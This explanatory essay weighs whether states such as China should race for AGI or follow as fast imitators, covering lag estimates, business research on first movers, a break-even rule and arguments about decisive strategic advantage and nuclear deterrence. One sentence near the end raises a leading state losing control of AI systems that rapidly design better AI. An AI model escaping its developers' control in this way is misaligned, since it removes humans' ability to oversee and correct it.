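# Following Instead of Racing: The Fast-Follower Strategy for States That Doubt AGI Will Be Decisive

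## What a fast follower is, and how the idea reached AI strategy

A fast follower is an actor that lets someone else make the costly first advance in a technology, then reproduces it quickly and more cheaply. The phrase comes from business strategy. In debates about AI, it describes an option for any state whose developers trail the leaders, above all China, whose developers trail those of the United States.

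Such a state can try to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Or it can let the leader pay for the discoveries, copy them, and focus on using AI in factories, hospitals and armies. Being first is expensive. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and projections put total US spending on AI computing infrastructure above $2.8 trillion by 2029. Whether another state should try to match that depends on how valuable it thinks AGI would be and how much it would lose by getting it second.

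### Measuring the distance behind

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months and a slow one many years, so a follower one year behind could miss all of a fast takeoff but lose little by being behind in a slow one.

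People often confuse two measures of how far behind a follower is. The lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. Using an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a seven-month lag is a gap of roughly eight points. If the leader doubled its pace and the follower stayed exactly seven months behind, the gap would double to about 16 points after seven months at the faster pace.

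Lag is also a measure of how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, but a follower planning ahead needs to know how long it will take to reach today's frontier. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K3 was about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure. For the second, the trend lines had Chinese models matching Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic launched in April 2026, about eleven months after that launch. On another index, weighted towards agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. All of these figures use release dates. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, so if American companies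 hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### What sets a follower apart

A fast follower trains its own models, employs researchers who understand the leader's methods, and has enough compute to reproduce an advance within months. A state that abstains does none of this and buys or rents AI from abroad. In scaling01's view, Europe is close to this second position, with the money and talent to compete but no meaningful interest so far in doing so.

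A state that races and loses can end up as far behind the leader as a follower, after spending much more. It has paid for frontier research, including all the experiments that failed, whereas the follower has let the leader find out which ones fail. Specialising in one part of the supply chain differs from both racing and following. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that advanced chipmaking depends on, which gives the Netherlands income and some bargaining power but not a capable model of its own.

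A state can also follow in one part of AI while trying to lead in another. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the contest into compute, models and applications. He describes China as far behind in compute and somewhat behind in models, but aiming to win on applications.

### Following by choice and following by constraint

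A state may follow because it doubts that getting to AGI first is worth the expense, or because it lacks the chips or money to do anything else. The two kinds of follower look alike from outside, since both do modest training runs and officially promote practical uses of AI. If they obtain more chips, the constrained follower will probably start racing, while the state that follows by choice will use most of the new chips to run AI for its industries.

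China fits either reading. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes its plan, drawing mostly on personal conversations. By his account, China is working to catch up in chip production, which it expects to take ten years. Meanwhile, it accepts models one or two years behind the American ones, and relies on smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the lag from growing to four or five years. It then tries to get more out of its weaker models by building them into robots, drones and factories. Alexander attributes the plan partly to a shortage of compute, since the United States has about ten times as much, and partly to disbelief in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He argues that a government that expected superintelligence would not be so relaxed about a lag of one or two years. But it is hard to infer disbelief from calm, because a government with a tenth of its rival's compute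 has no better option and might look just as calm whatever it believed.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, leans towards constraint. She argues in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that it would make no sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. But the same article reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which is evidence against constraint. This is stronger evidence than official calm, because a government can pool chips it already has without importing any. It is not conclusive, because Beijing may have judged even the pooled total too small.

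The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *The State of Chinese AI*, in November 2024, that Chinese labs were following by choice and that lifting the American chip sanctions would not change the big picture. Gwern reckoned that China probably had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips by then, but in small lots that nobody had gathered into one large data centre. In Gwern's account, Chinese labs were "chasing Western taillights" because copying was the safer bet and nobody at the big companies had the will to do more. Gwern called this an extreme case made for the sake of argument and did not claim much confidence in it.

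The two explanations may be inseparable. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that labs short of compute have a reason to favour theories of AGI in which compute matters less, such as the theory that general intelligence will need robots learning from the physical world. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, she writes that constraint, official priorities and sincere belief have probably "coevolved". If she is right, the shortage helped to produce the doubt, which could fade once the labs have enough chips.

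### From second movers to a Chinese AI strategy

Business scholars worked out the logic of following long before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the standard advice to firms was to be first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, gave reasons to doubt this advice. Late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until it is clearer which technology works and what customers want. A major shift in technology may also give them a new way into the market, and incumbents are often slow to adapt.

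Later research made pioneering look worse still. Golder and Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed, and that earlier studies had overlooked many of these failures and counted followers as pioneers. In 2003, Boulding and Christen found that being first lowered long-run profits on average.

Marvin Lieberman's 2010 encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* describes the kind of firm that does best by following. It is large and established, with factories and distribution already in place. It watches the young market and enters around the time a "dominant design" emerges, meaning a product format that suits most customers at low cost. By then the pioneers have paid for the experiments. To keep its lead, a pioneer needs a way to defend it, for instance by keeping the technology secret or making it costly for customers to switch. Secrecy is hard to sustain where technology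 moves quickly, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog.

China, with its manufacturing base, resembles Lieberman's established firm, but the comparison has limits. A firm that gets its timing wrong in one market can try another, while a state that gets AGI wrong may not have a second chance. Rapid progress favours followers in ordinary markets because it makes the pioneer's product out of date, but it could favour the leader in AI if the leader's systems help to build their own successors.

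Gwern brought the idea to AI strategy in November 2024, in a comment on *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had just called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and one of its commissioners had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. Gwern's comment soon reached more readers when Larks (2024) reposted nearly all of it in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*.

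Gwern was summarising a podcast by Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who had just spent three weeks in China. According to Gwern's summary, China had no Manhattan Project for AI and no interest in an arms race. Its leaders were focused on chips, Taiwan and demographics, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without their explicit approval. If anything important happened, "fast-follower China" could catch up a few years later and sell the results more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did to Tesla, and so make the money even if Americans got the historical credit.

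Gwern attributed the Chinese attitude to apathy, and imagined Xi Jinping seeing an American AGI, realising how badly he had blundered, and ordering a crash programme to build one within a year. But Gwern was mainly criticising the American hawks, and asked in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the United States would do with its year or two of supremacy. It could sabotage Chinese AI programmes, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. If the leader has no plan for using its lead, a follower has little to fear from coming second. Gwern posed this as a challenge and did not claim to have settled it, so a state that relies on the leader having no plan is guessing.

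Hsu had described something rather different on his podcast, Manifold. He reported "quiet confidence" among Chinese investors and technologists that China would get its AI training done and would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. He spoke of national plans to build and power data centres and to make the chips for them domestically. He allowed that China might not fully catch up, but said nobody he met seemed worried. Gwern took his remark about "mafia" behaviour as a sign that Chinese science avoids daring leaps, but Hsu was talking about careers and promotions in academic physics, and he added that applied science did not really have the problem.

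In a comment on Larks's repost, 1a3orn pointed out the mismatch and called Gwern's version "somewhat lossy". Hsu then issued his own correction, which another commenter copied into the thread. He wrote that Chinese government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier in AI, including AGI and beyond, and that they pursue obvious wins in a coordinated way. According to Hsu, one does not find top officials who expect AI to bring doom or a singularity.

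Neither account is strong evidence about Chinese policy. Hsu relied on private conversations, many of which he could not disclose, and Gwern relied on second-hand information and knows no Mandarin. The correction still matters because the two versions would cost a state very different amounts. A country that waits for AGI to appear before it starts catching up has to find chips, data centres and experienced teams all at once. In Hsu's account, China pays for these continuously so that it never falls far behind, and this is the version that should be called fast following. A fast follower may also want AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says that Chinese labs take AGI more seriously than most people believe but still see themselves as fast followers, leaving the Americans to deal with the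 hard problems of alignment and security.

### Two separate doubts

The American case for racing rests on three beliefs, which Transformer traces to policy circles in the Biden years: AGI is close, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever gets it first will dominate everyone else. Strategists call this dominance a decisive strategic advantage. A state can decline to race because it doubts either the timing or the dominance, even if it accepts the other.

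A state that expects AGI to come late may still fully accept that it will decide the balance of power. The Chinese researchers whom Qian surveys tend to expect a slow route through robotics and physical experience, with no sudden explosion of software improving itself. A state that shares this view follows rather than races because a sprint now would waste money, and it has to keep checking whether that is still true. The checks have become less reassuring, because the length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, by the estimate that scaling01 uses. Even if AGI is twenty years away, its takeoff could last only a few months, which would catch out a state that had prepared only for the long wait.

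A state that doubts AGI will be decisive is doubting how much the first country to build it would gain, so it can expect AGI next year and still be content to follow. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a race without a finish line, in which competitors can and will replicate whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. A state that follows for this reason takes a larger risk than one that follows because it thinks AGI is far off. Better models will give some warning if AGI is coming early, but a state that is wrong about dominance may find out only after a rival has used its lead.

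## The argument for following, premise by premise

The argument for following has four premises:

1. Imitation is cheaper than invention.
2. The follower can copy each advance soon enough.
3. The money it saves earns more in applications than in frontier research.
4. Being second costs little.

If all four premises are true of a state, it gets most of the leader's benefits for less money. How much it gains by following depends on the cost of imitation and the return on applications, while how much it risks depends on how fast it can copy and how much it loses by coming second.

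### Premise 1: imitation is cheaper than invention

Economists had long known that cheap imitation weakens the incentive to invent, but hardly anyone had tried to measure its cost before Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner did so in 1981. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes what they did. They collected figures from firms in the American Northeast on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They counted every cost of developing and introducing a copy, from applied research to building the plant and starting up marketing. On average, the imitator spent 65% of what the innovator had spent and took 70% of the time. (For 14 of the products no imitator had appeared yet, so the innovating firm supplied an estimate.)

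For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent, often because the innovator had built up know-how over years of work on related products, and outsiders could not easily get that know-how or find it in patents. A 1987 survey by Levin and colleagues, cited by the economist Scherer, also suggests that copying is rarely very cheap. In 86% of the industries surveyed, duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half of what the first mover had spent on research and development (R&D).

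The saving could be larger in AI, because the leader spends so much of its money finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that less than 10% of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that already knew what worked could, in theory, skip much of this spending.

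If followers skip exploration, final training runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute than of a leader's. Denain and Wu checked this for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which fits the theory, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which is close to OpenAI's. They consider three companies too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of its R&D compute budget on work other than final runs, so followers evidently still do a lot of exploration.

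Know-how is the main obstacle here too. Training a large model is a difficult engineering job, and a state that buys the chips without hiring people who have done it before may spend at least as much as the original developer did, as imitators did in about one in seven of the cases Mansfield studied.

A follower also saves money by waiting. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips and algorithms had both improved. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price.

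### Premise 2: the follower can copy soon enough

Imitators became much faster during the twentieth century. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites a study of 46 major product innovations, in which the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the century to 3.4 years for innovations between 1967 and 1986.

In AI the delay is a matter of months. Epoch AI measured an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) gives an estimate of three to six months, and Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society estimates two to three. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that whatever the best models can do is likely to be widely available in less than a year.

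A follower that waits for the leader's product before starting work cannot get delays this short. Mansfield and his colleagues timed each imitator from the start of its own research. If an invention took five years and the copy took 70% as long, an imitator that started on launch day would be three and a half years behind. To stay within months of the leader, a follower has to work on the same problems at the same time, which reduces the saving from imitation.

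Pilz and his co-authors raise the most important objection. They treat a model's performance as a function of what its developer spends on training compute, and assume that better chips and algorithms raise this function for everyone over time. Any given level of performance then gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). But any given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the biggest spender moves on to a better model while the others are catching up with its old one. A follower can therefore copy every model within a year and still never have the best one.

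Whether an older model is good enough depends on what it is for. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. But where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, a small edge can bring most of the reward. Copying within a year may therefore be soon enough for a factory but much too late for an army defending its networks against a stronger system.

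Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have historically increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms to themselves, both of which widen their lead. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind Z.ai, warned at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that China's gap with the United States might be growing, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

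### Premise 3: the savings earn more in applications

OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A state that does not try to match this spending can put money into using AI instead. China's "AI Plus" initiative, for example, supports the use of AI in scientific research, manufacturing, education and health care.

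Graylin argues that models are becoming a commodity. By his figures, the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. He thinks that when good models are that cheap, the advantage goes to whoever uses them most effectively.

Lieberman and Montgomery cite research on companies that made lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Those that moved first to a new generation of tools did badly if other suppliers did not have the necessary masks and chemical coatings ready. A frontier model could likewise earn little in an economy whose companies lack the data, equipment or trained staff to use it.

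But the leader can spend on applications too. In the United States, private companies pay for most frontier research, so Washington does not have to give up adoption to fund it, and American factories and hospitals can use the better models. The premise can still be true of the follower's own budget, since a yuan spent on using AI in a car plant may earn more than a yuan spent on a training run. In a contest for relative power, however, the follower must also be enough better than the leader at adoption to make up for its weaker models.

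### Premise 4: being second costs little

Montgomery and Lieberman identified three ways a pioneer can profit from its head start. It can stay ahead in technology, take scarce resources before rivals do, and win customers who would then find it costly to switch. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

These advantages are real but usually modest. Money market funds are easy for rivals to copy, yet the first fund to enter had an average market share of 29.2%, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. Boulding and Christen found that pioneers earn lower profits than followers in the long run, but only after 12 to 14 years. Until then, pioneers tend to earn more. A company might accept that wait, but a state that expects AGI within a decade can take little comfort from an advantage that would arrive afterwards.

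Customers have so far shown little loyalty to any AI model. Graylin notes that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month in 2025. Scarce resources are a bigger worry for the follower, because it can't buy chips that the leader has already bought. A leader can also use the profits from one generation of a product to win the next. Lieberman and Montgomery describe Samsung doing this in memory chips. It dominated the market at the start of each generation, when prices were high, and spent the profits on developing the next one.

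For whole countries, the historical record is more reassuring. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich without changing the balance of power, and that every developed country now has all three. He compares AI to the stealth bomber. When the United States built one, its rivals still had planes that were only slightly worse. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or did not. He thought AI would resemble nuclear weapons only in a fast takeoff, which he doubted would happen while computing power remained the bottleneck.

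But evidence about funds, memory chips and cars describes the usual disadvantage of coming second, and AGI would be dangerous to a follower precisely if it were an exception. A state that is 90% sure it would lose little by coming second still has to consider what would happen if it were wrong.

### China's version of the argument

The plan that Alexander attributed to China in November 2025, which some observers call "fast follow", depends on all four premises. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that most advances in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen, so copying is cheap. China accepts a lag of one or two years, which he estimates at between half a generation and a full generation of models, where a generation is a step like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. China pins its hopes for applications on fields where it already outdoes the United States, such as most advanced manufacturing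 and the building of solar power and high-speed rail. Alexander imagines an American GPT-7 answering questions in a data centre while a Chinese GPT-6 helps to run schools, factories and drones. The fourth premise, that coming second does little harm, rests on the Chinese disbelief in superintelligence.

The weakest part of the plan is its assumption that the delay will stay at one or two years, because that depends on chips China does not control. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips, only about twice as much. American export policy and enforcement therefore strongly affect whether China's copies arrive soon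 enough.

The disbelief may not last either. Alexander noted one exception, Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting confirmed that Liang is devoted to building AGI, and Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. These are signs about laboratories, not about the leadership, which would have to order a race.

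### A break-even rule

How sure does a state have to be before it can safely follow? A simple rule gives an idea. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. It needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that AGI comes within the planning period and is decisive.
- G is what the state gains by following instead of racing if that does not happen.
- L is what the state loses if it does happen and a rival shuts it out.
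- q is the amount by which racing raises the state's chance of avoiding that loss.

With probability 1 − p, racing turns out to be a waste and costs the state G. With probability p, racing is worth qL, the size of the loss times the extra chance of escaping it. Following is therefore better when (1 − p)G is greater than pqL, which rearranges to:

p < G / (G + qL)

Let G be 1 and L be 50, so exclusion is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary race. If racing improves the state's chances by 20 percentage points (q = 0.2), then qL is 10 and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If racing improves them by only 5 points, qL is 2.5 and the threshold rises to about 29%. The table gives the threshold for other values, with G at 1.

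| | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 91% | 67% | 33% |
| L = 50 | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| L = 500 | 17% | 4% | 1% |

Mild doubt that AGI will be decisive does not justify following when the possible loss is large. With L at 50 and q at 0.2, a government that is 85% sure there will be no decisive AGI in the period should still race, because the remaining 15% is above the threshold. But a state with hardly any chance of winning should follow even if it thinks decisive AGI is likely. If racing would improve its chances by one percentage point, it should follow unless it puts the probability of decisive AGI above 67%.

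The rule oddly implies that a state certain AGI will be decisive should race for even the tiniest chance of success, because it gives the money saved by following no value if AGI is decisive. If that money were worth the same whether or not AGI is decisive, the state should follow whenever G is greater than pqL. With L at 50, any state that could improve its chances by less than two percentage points should then follow, however confident it is that AGI will be decisive.

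The choice of L matters at least as much. Anyone who sets it high enough, for instance by treating the loss of national independence as infinitely bad, can justify racing at any probability. The rule also leaves out the danger that racing creates, which would be another reason to follow.

### China and a middle power

For China, there is a rough guide to q. At the same Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders in the next three to five years was below 20%, and that even 20% was very optimistic (Liu, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*). Caixin Global's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026) reports that he blamed gaps in investment and research.

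Lin's figure measures something different from q. China may not need to overtake anyone to avoid being shut out, and a national sprint would give its companies more money than they have now, so q could be higher than that figure. But q counts only the chance that racing adds, and a close follower already has some chance of avoiding the loss, which lowers q. Chinese companies would also start a sprint far behind, since American computing infrastructure is ten to a hundred times larger by the estimate The Decoder reports.

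If q lies between 0.05 and 0.2 and L is 50, China's threshold is between 9% and 29%. A leadership that gives decisive AGI a 5% chance should follow, and one that gives it a 30% chance should race. Between 9% and 29%, the answer depends on how much a sprint would achieve. This leaves less room for error than the relaxed attitude Alexander describes would suggest, and a modest change in Beijing's estimate could change the decision.

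A middle power has a much easier choice. Europe received 3% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, against 12.1% for the United States and 74.2% for China, according to Green European Journal. Patents are a poor guide to who can build frontier models, but few people would expect a single European country to win a race against both. If its q is 0.01, it should race only if it thinks decisive AGI is more likely than not. An ally of the leader may also have less to lose, because it can hope to keep its access to the leader's systems. If that lowers L from 50 to 10, the threshold rises to 91%.

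However, the rule compares only following and racing. A middle power might do better by renting AI from abroad than by paying for its own laboratories. Several middle powers could also pool their money and chips. If that raised their joint q from 0.01 to 0.05 with L at 50, the threshold would fall from 67% to 29%, and racing could start to look reasonable for the group even though it made no sense for any member alone.

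### Why "late" and "not decisive" lead to different policies

Doubt about timing and doubt about dominance both lower p, so two states can reach the same low p for different reasons. Suppose one government thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the period and a 60% chance of being decisive if it does. Another puts those chances at 75% and 8%. Both get a p of 6%, so with a threshold of 9%, both should follow.

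Suppose AI improves quickly and both governments become certain that AGI will arrive within the next period. For the government that had expected AGI to arrive late, p jumps to 60%, far above the threshold, so it should race. For the government that doubts AGI would be decisive, p rises only to 8%, so it should keep following. As long as the chance of AGI being decisive is below the threshold, no news about timing can make racing worthwhile.

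So a state that expects AGI late has a reason to wait and decide again later, as long as it can still join the race then. Waiting may also improve its position. Alexander expects China to be able to compete seriously on compute from about 2035, and to have a large advantage after that because of its factories and energy supply. If AGI comes after that date, China will have saved its money while its q was low and can race when its q is high. If AGI comes in 2030, China will have to decide with far fewer chips than its rival.

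A state that doubts AGI would be decisive should change its mind only if it sees evidence that a lead in AI gives its holder power over others. An example would be a country using a better model to disable a rival's defences before the rival can copy the model.

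## Would AGI let one state dominate the rest?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A follower should worry about smaller advantages too, because a rival that could disarm it or ruin its economy at will could dictate terms to it without ruling anyone else.

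Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but set out the reasoning behind such predictions. Many AGI systems working together could speed up science and economic growth. The country that controlled them would become far richer and more advanced than its rivals, with far stronger armed forces.

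For one state to dominate the rest in this way, four things have to happen:

1. The leader gets far enough ahead.
2. It stays ahead for long enough to act.
3. It can turn its lead into power over its rivals.
4. It uses that power.

If each of these four steps has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. If each has a 60% chance, it is 13%. In the earlier example (with L at 50 and q at 0.2), the threshold for racing is 9% for a state that is certain AGI is coming, so a small disagreement about each step can reverse the decision. The steps also depend on each other, because a bigger lead is easier to keep and to use. Anyone who judges each step separately, with today's small leads in mind, will underestimate the combined chance.

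### Getting far enough ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Progress may be continuous enough that dominance depends on the distance between rivals. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A follower would then be safe as long as it stayed close. People who favour racing seem to assume instead that at some level AI beats everything below it, including the level just before.

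Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could let one actor dominate, because a lead of the same length matters more when progress is faster. He restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He reckoned that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of its competitors would probably have been able to defeat them all. If AI brings similar changes 10 times faster, a lead of three years would be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months would be. By this reasoning, Chinese models' average lag of seven months behind American ones would become decisive at about 51 times the industrial pace. At 10 times the industrial pace, it would be equivalent to a lag of only about six years in the industrial era. Kokotajlo admits that he has not studied the history in detail, and a lag between language models is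 not the same as a lag between whole economies.

He later found a mistake in his argument, which assumed that the leader could keep the same lead in months while everyone sped up. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that nobody else has. If its rivals discover 30 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up, but if they discover 300 a year, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead at that faster rate, the leader would need 900 secret ideas. It can accumulate that many only if much of its progress comes from its own secret research and not from discoveries that everyone can use.

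Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Gradual progress could therefore still let one actor dominate, but only if research becomes much more concentrated and secretive.

### Staying ahead

Leads in AI have not lasted long so far. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a burst of speed can open a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computing,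 open publication and the movement of researchers between employers and countries. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China.

Test scores can exaggerate this convergence. Two models that answer nearly every question correctly get similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. The figures also come from a time when people did almost all AI research. Abiri also accepts that a one-year lead might justify racing if it brought decisive benefits within that year.

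A follower can also steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would keep out a determined major power, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. To benefit from a stolen model, a state needs the chips to run it and the staff to improve it, which a fast follower has and an abstainer lacks.

A follower could also sabotage the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them, for instance by corrupting a model or disrupting a data centre's cooling. But such attacks are hard to improvise. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, took several years to prepare. A superpower's AI project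 would be a harder target. If hacking failed, the follower would have to threaten missile strikes on data centres and risk nuclear war.

The leader might also lose control of its systems, especially if AI began designing better AI very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this as a reason to doubt that any state would become dominant. But a follower would suffer from that loss of control along with everyone else.

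### Outgrowing everyone else

A leading state might be able to dominate the others without threatening anyone, by outgrowing them. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), imagines an economy in which AGI and robots do the work. The economy can then spend its output on more AGI and robots, which produce more output. Growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so the biggest economy pulls away from the others.

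Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries could band together and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind. He thinks a country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by his estimate a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

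Davidson mainly doubts that the leader could keep other countries from copying its technology. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best technology abroad, where they could make a lot of money. AI is also most valuable where there are factories for it to direct, and most factories are outside the United States. If a German company used American AI to design robots, it would build them in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely version is an American alliance that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. China therefore has more to fear from such an alliance than from the United States alone.

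In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that copying would be too slow to matter because engineers who take a foreign product apart work at human speed. If the leader is advancing 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead is like fifty years of ordinary military progress. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier has clues to start from.

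They had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo meant a country without superintelligent AI, while Davidson meant one that had good AI of its own or could buy it. Davidson then accepted that six months might be too long in a very fast takeoff, which he thought could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Their exchange suggests that a state with its own nearly up-to-date models has a much better chance of keeping up than one that relies on human engineers.

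### Getting past nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to dominating a country like China. Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. As long as a follower has that ability, even a leader with much better AI will find it hard to impose its will.

Some models of an AGI race leave out retaliation as an obstacle to dominance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the leader will dominate the second mover completely and that nobody can credibly threaten to strike back. In the model, making the possible catastrophe worse does not make either side more willing to wait. A nuclear-armed follower can learn little from this result, because the model assumes that the follower's weapons will not matter.

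AI might make those weapons matter less. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to do:

- stop the victim from launching its missiles on warning of an attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its missile silos
- shoot down any missiles that survive
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

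Pimpale argues that this is physically possible and that nobody has managed it because it costs too much. Satellites with radar and lasers could look for submarines, and underwater drones could follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. This would reduce deaths from tens of millions to perhaps tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo.

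The figures in the article do not quite support this. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the missile's cost. To make defence clearly cheaper, he supposes an interceptor costing $100,000, a hundredfold cut. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31% and 51% of their budgets on producing and launching what they sell. If AI eliminated all their other costs, their total spending would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects some of this, because much of the price of specialised parts pays for research and testing.

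He also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same. That may be true of a state without advanced AI, but a follower one year behind could make many of the same savings a year later. His argument therefore applies more to states that fall far behind than to a close second.

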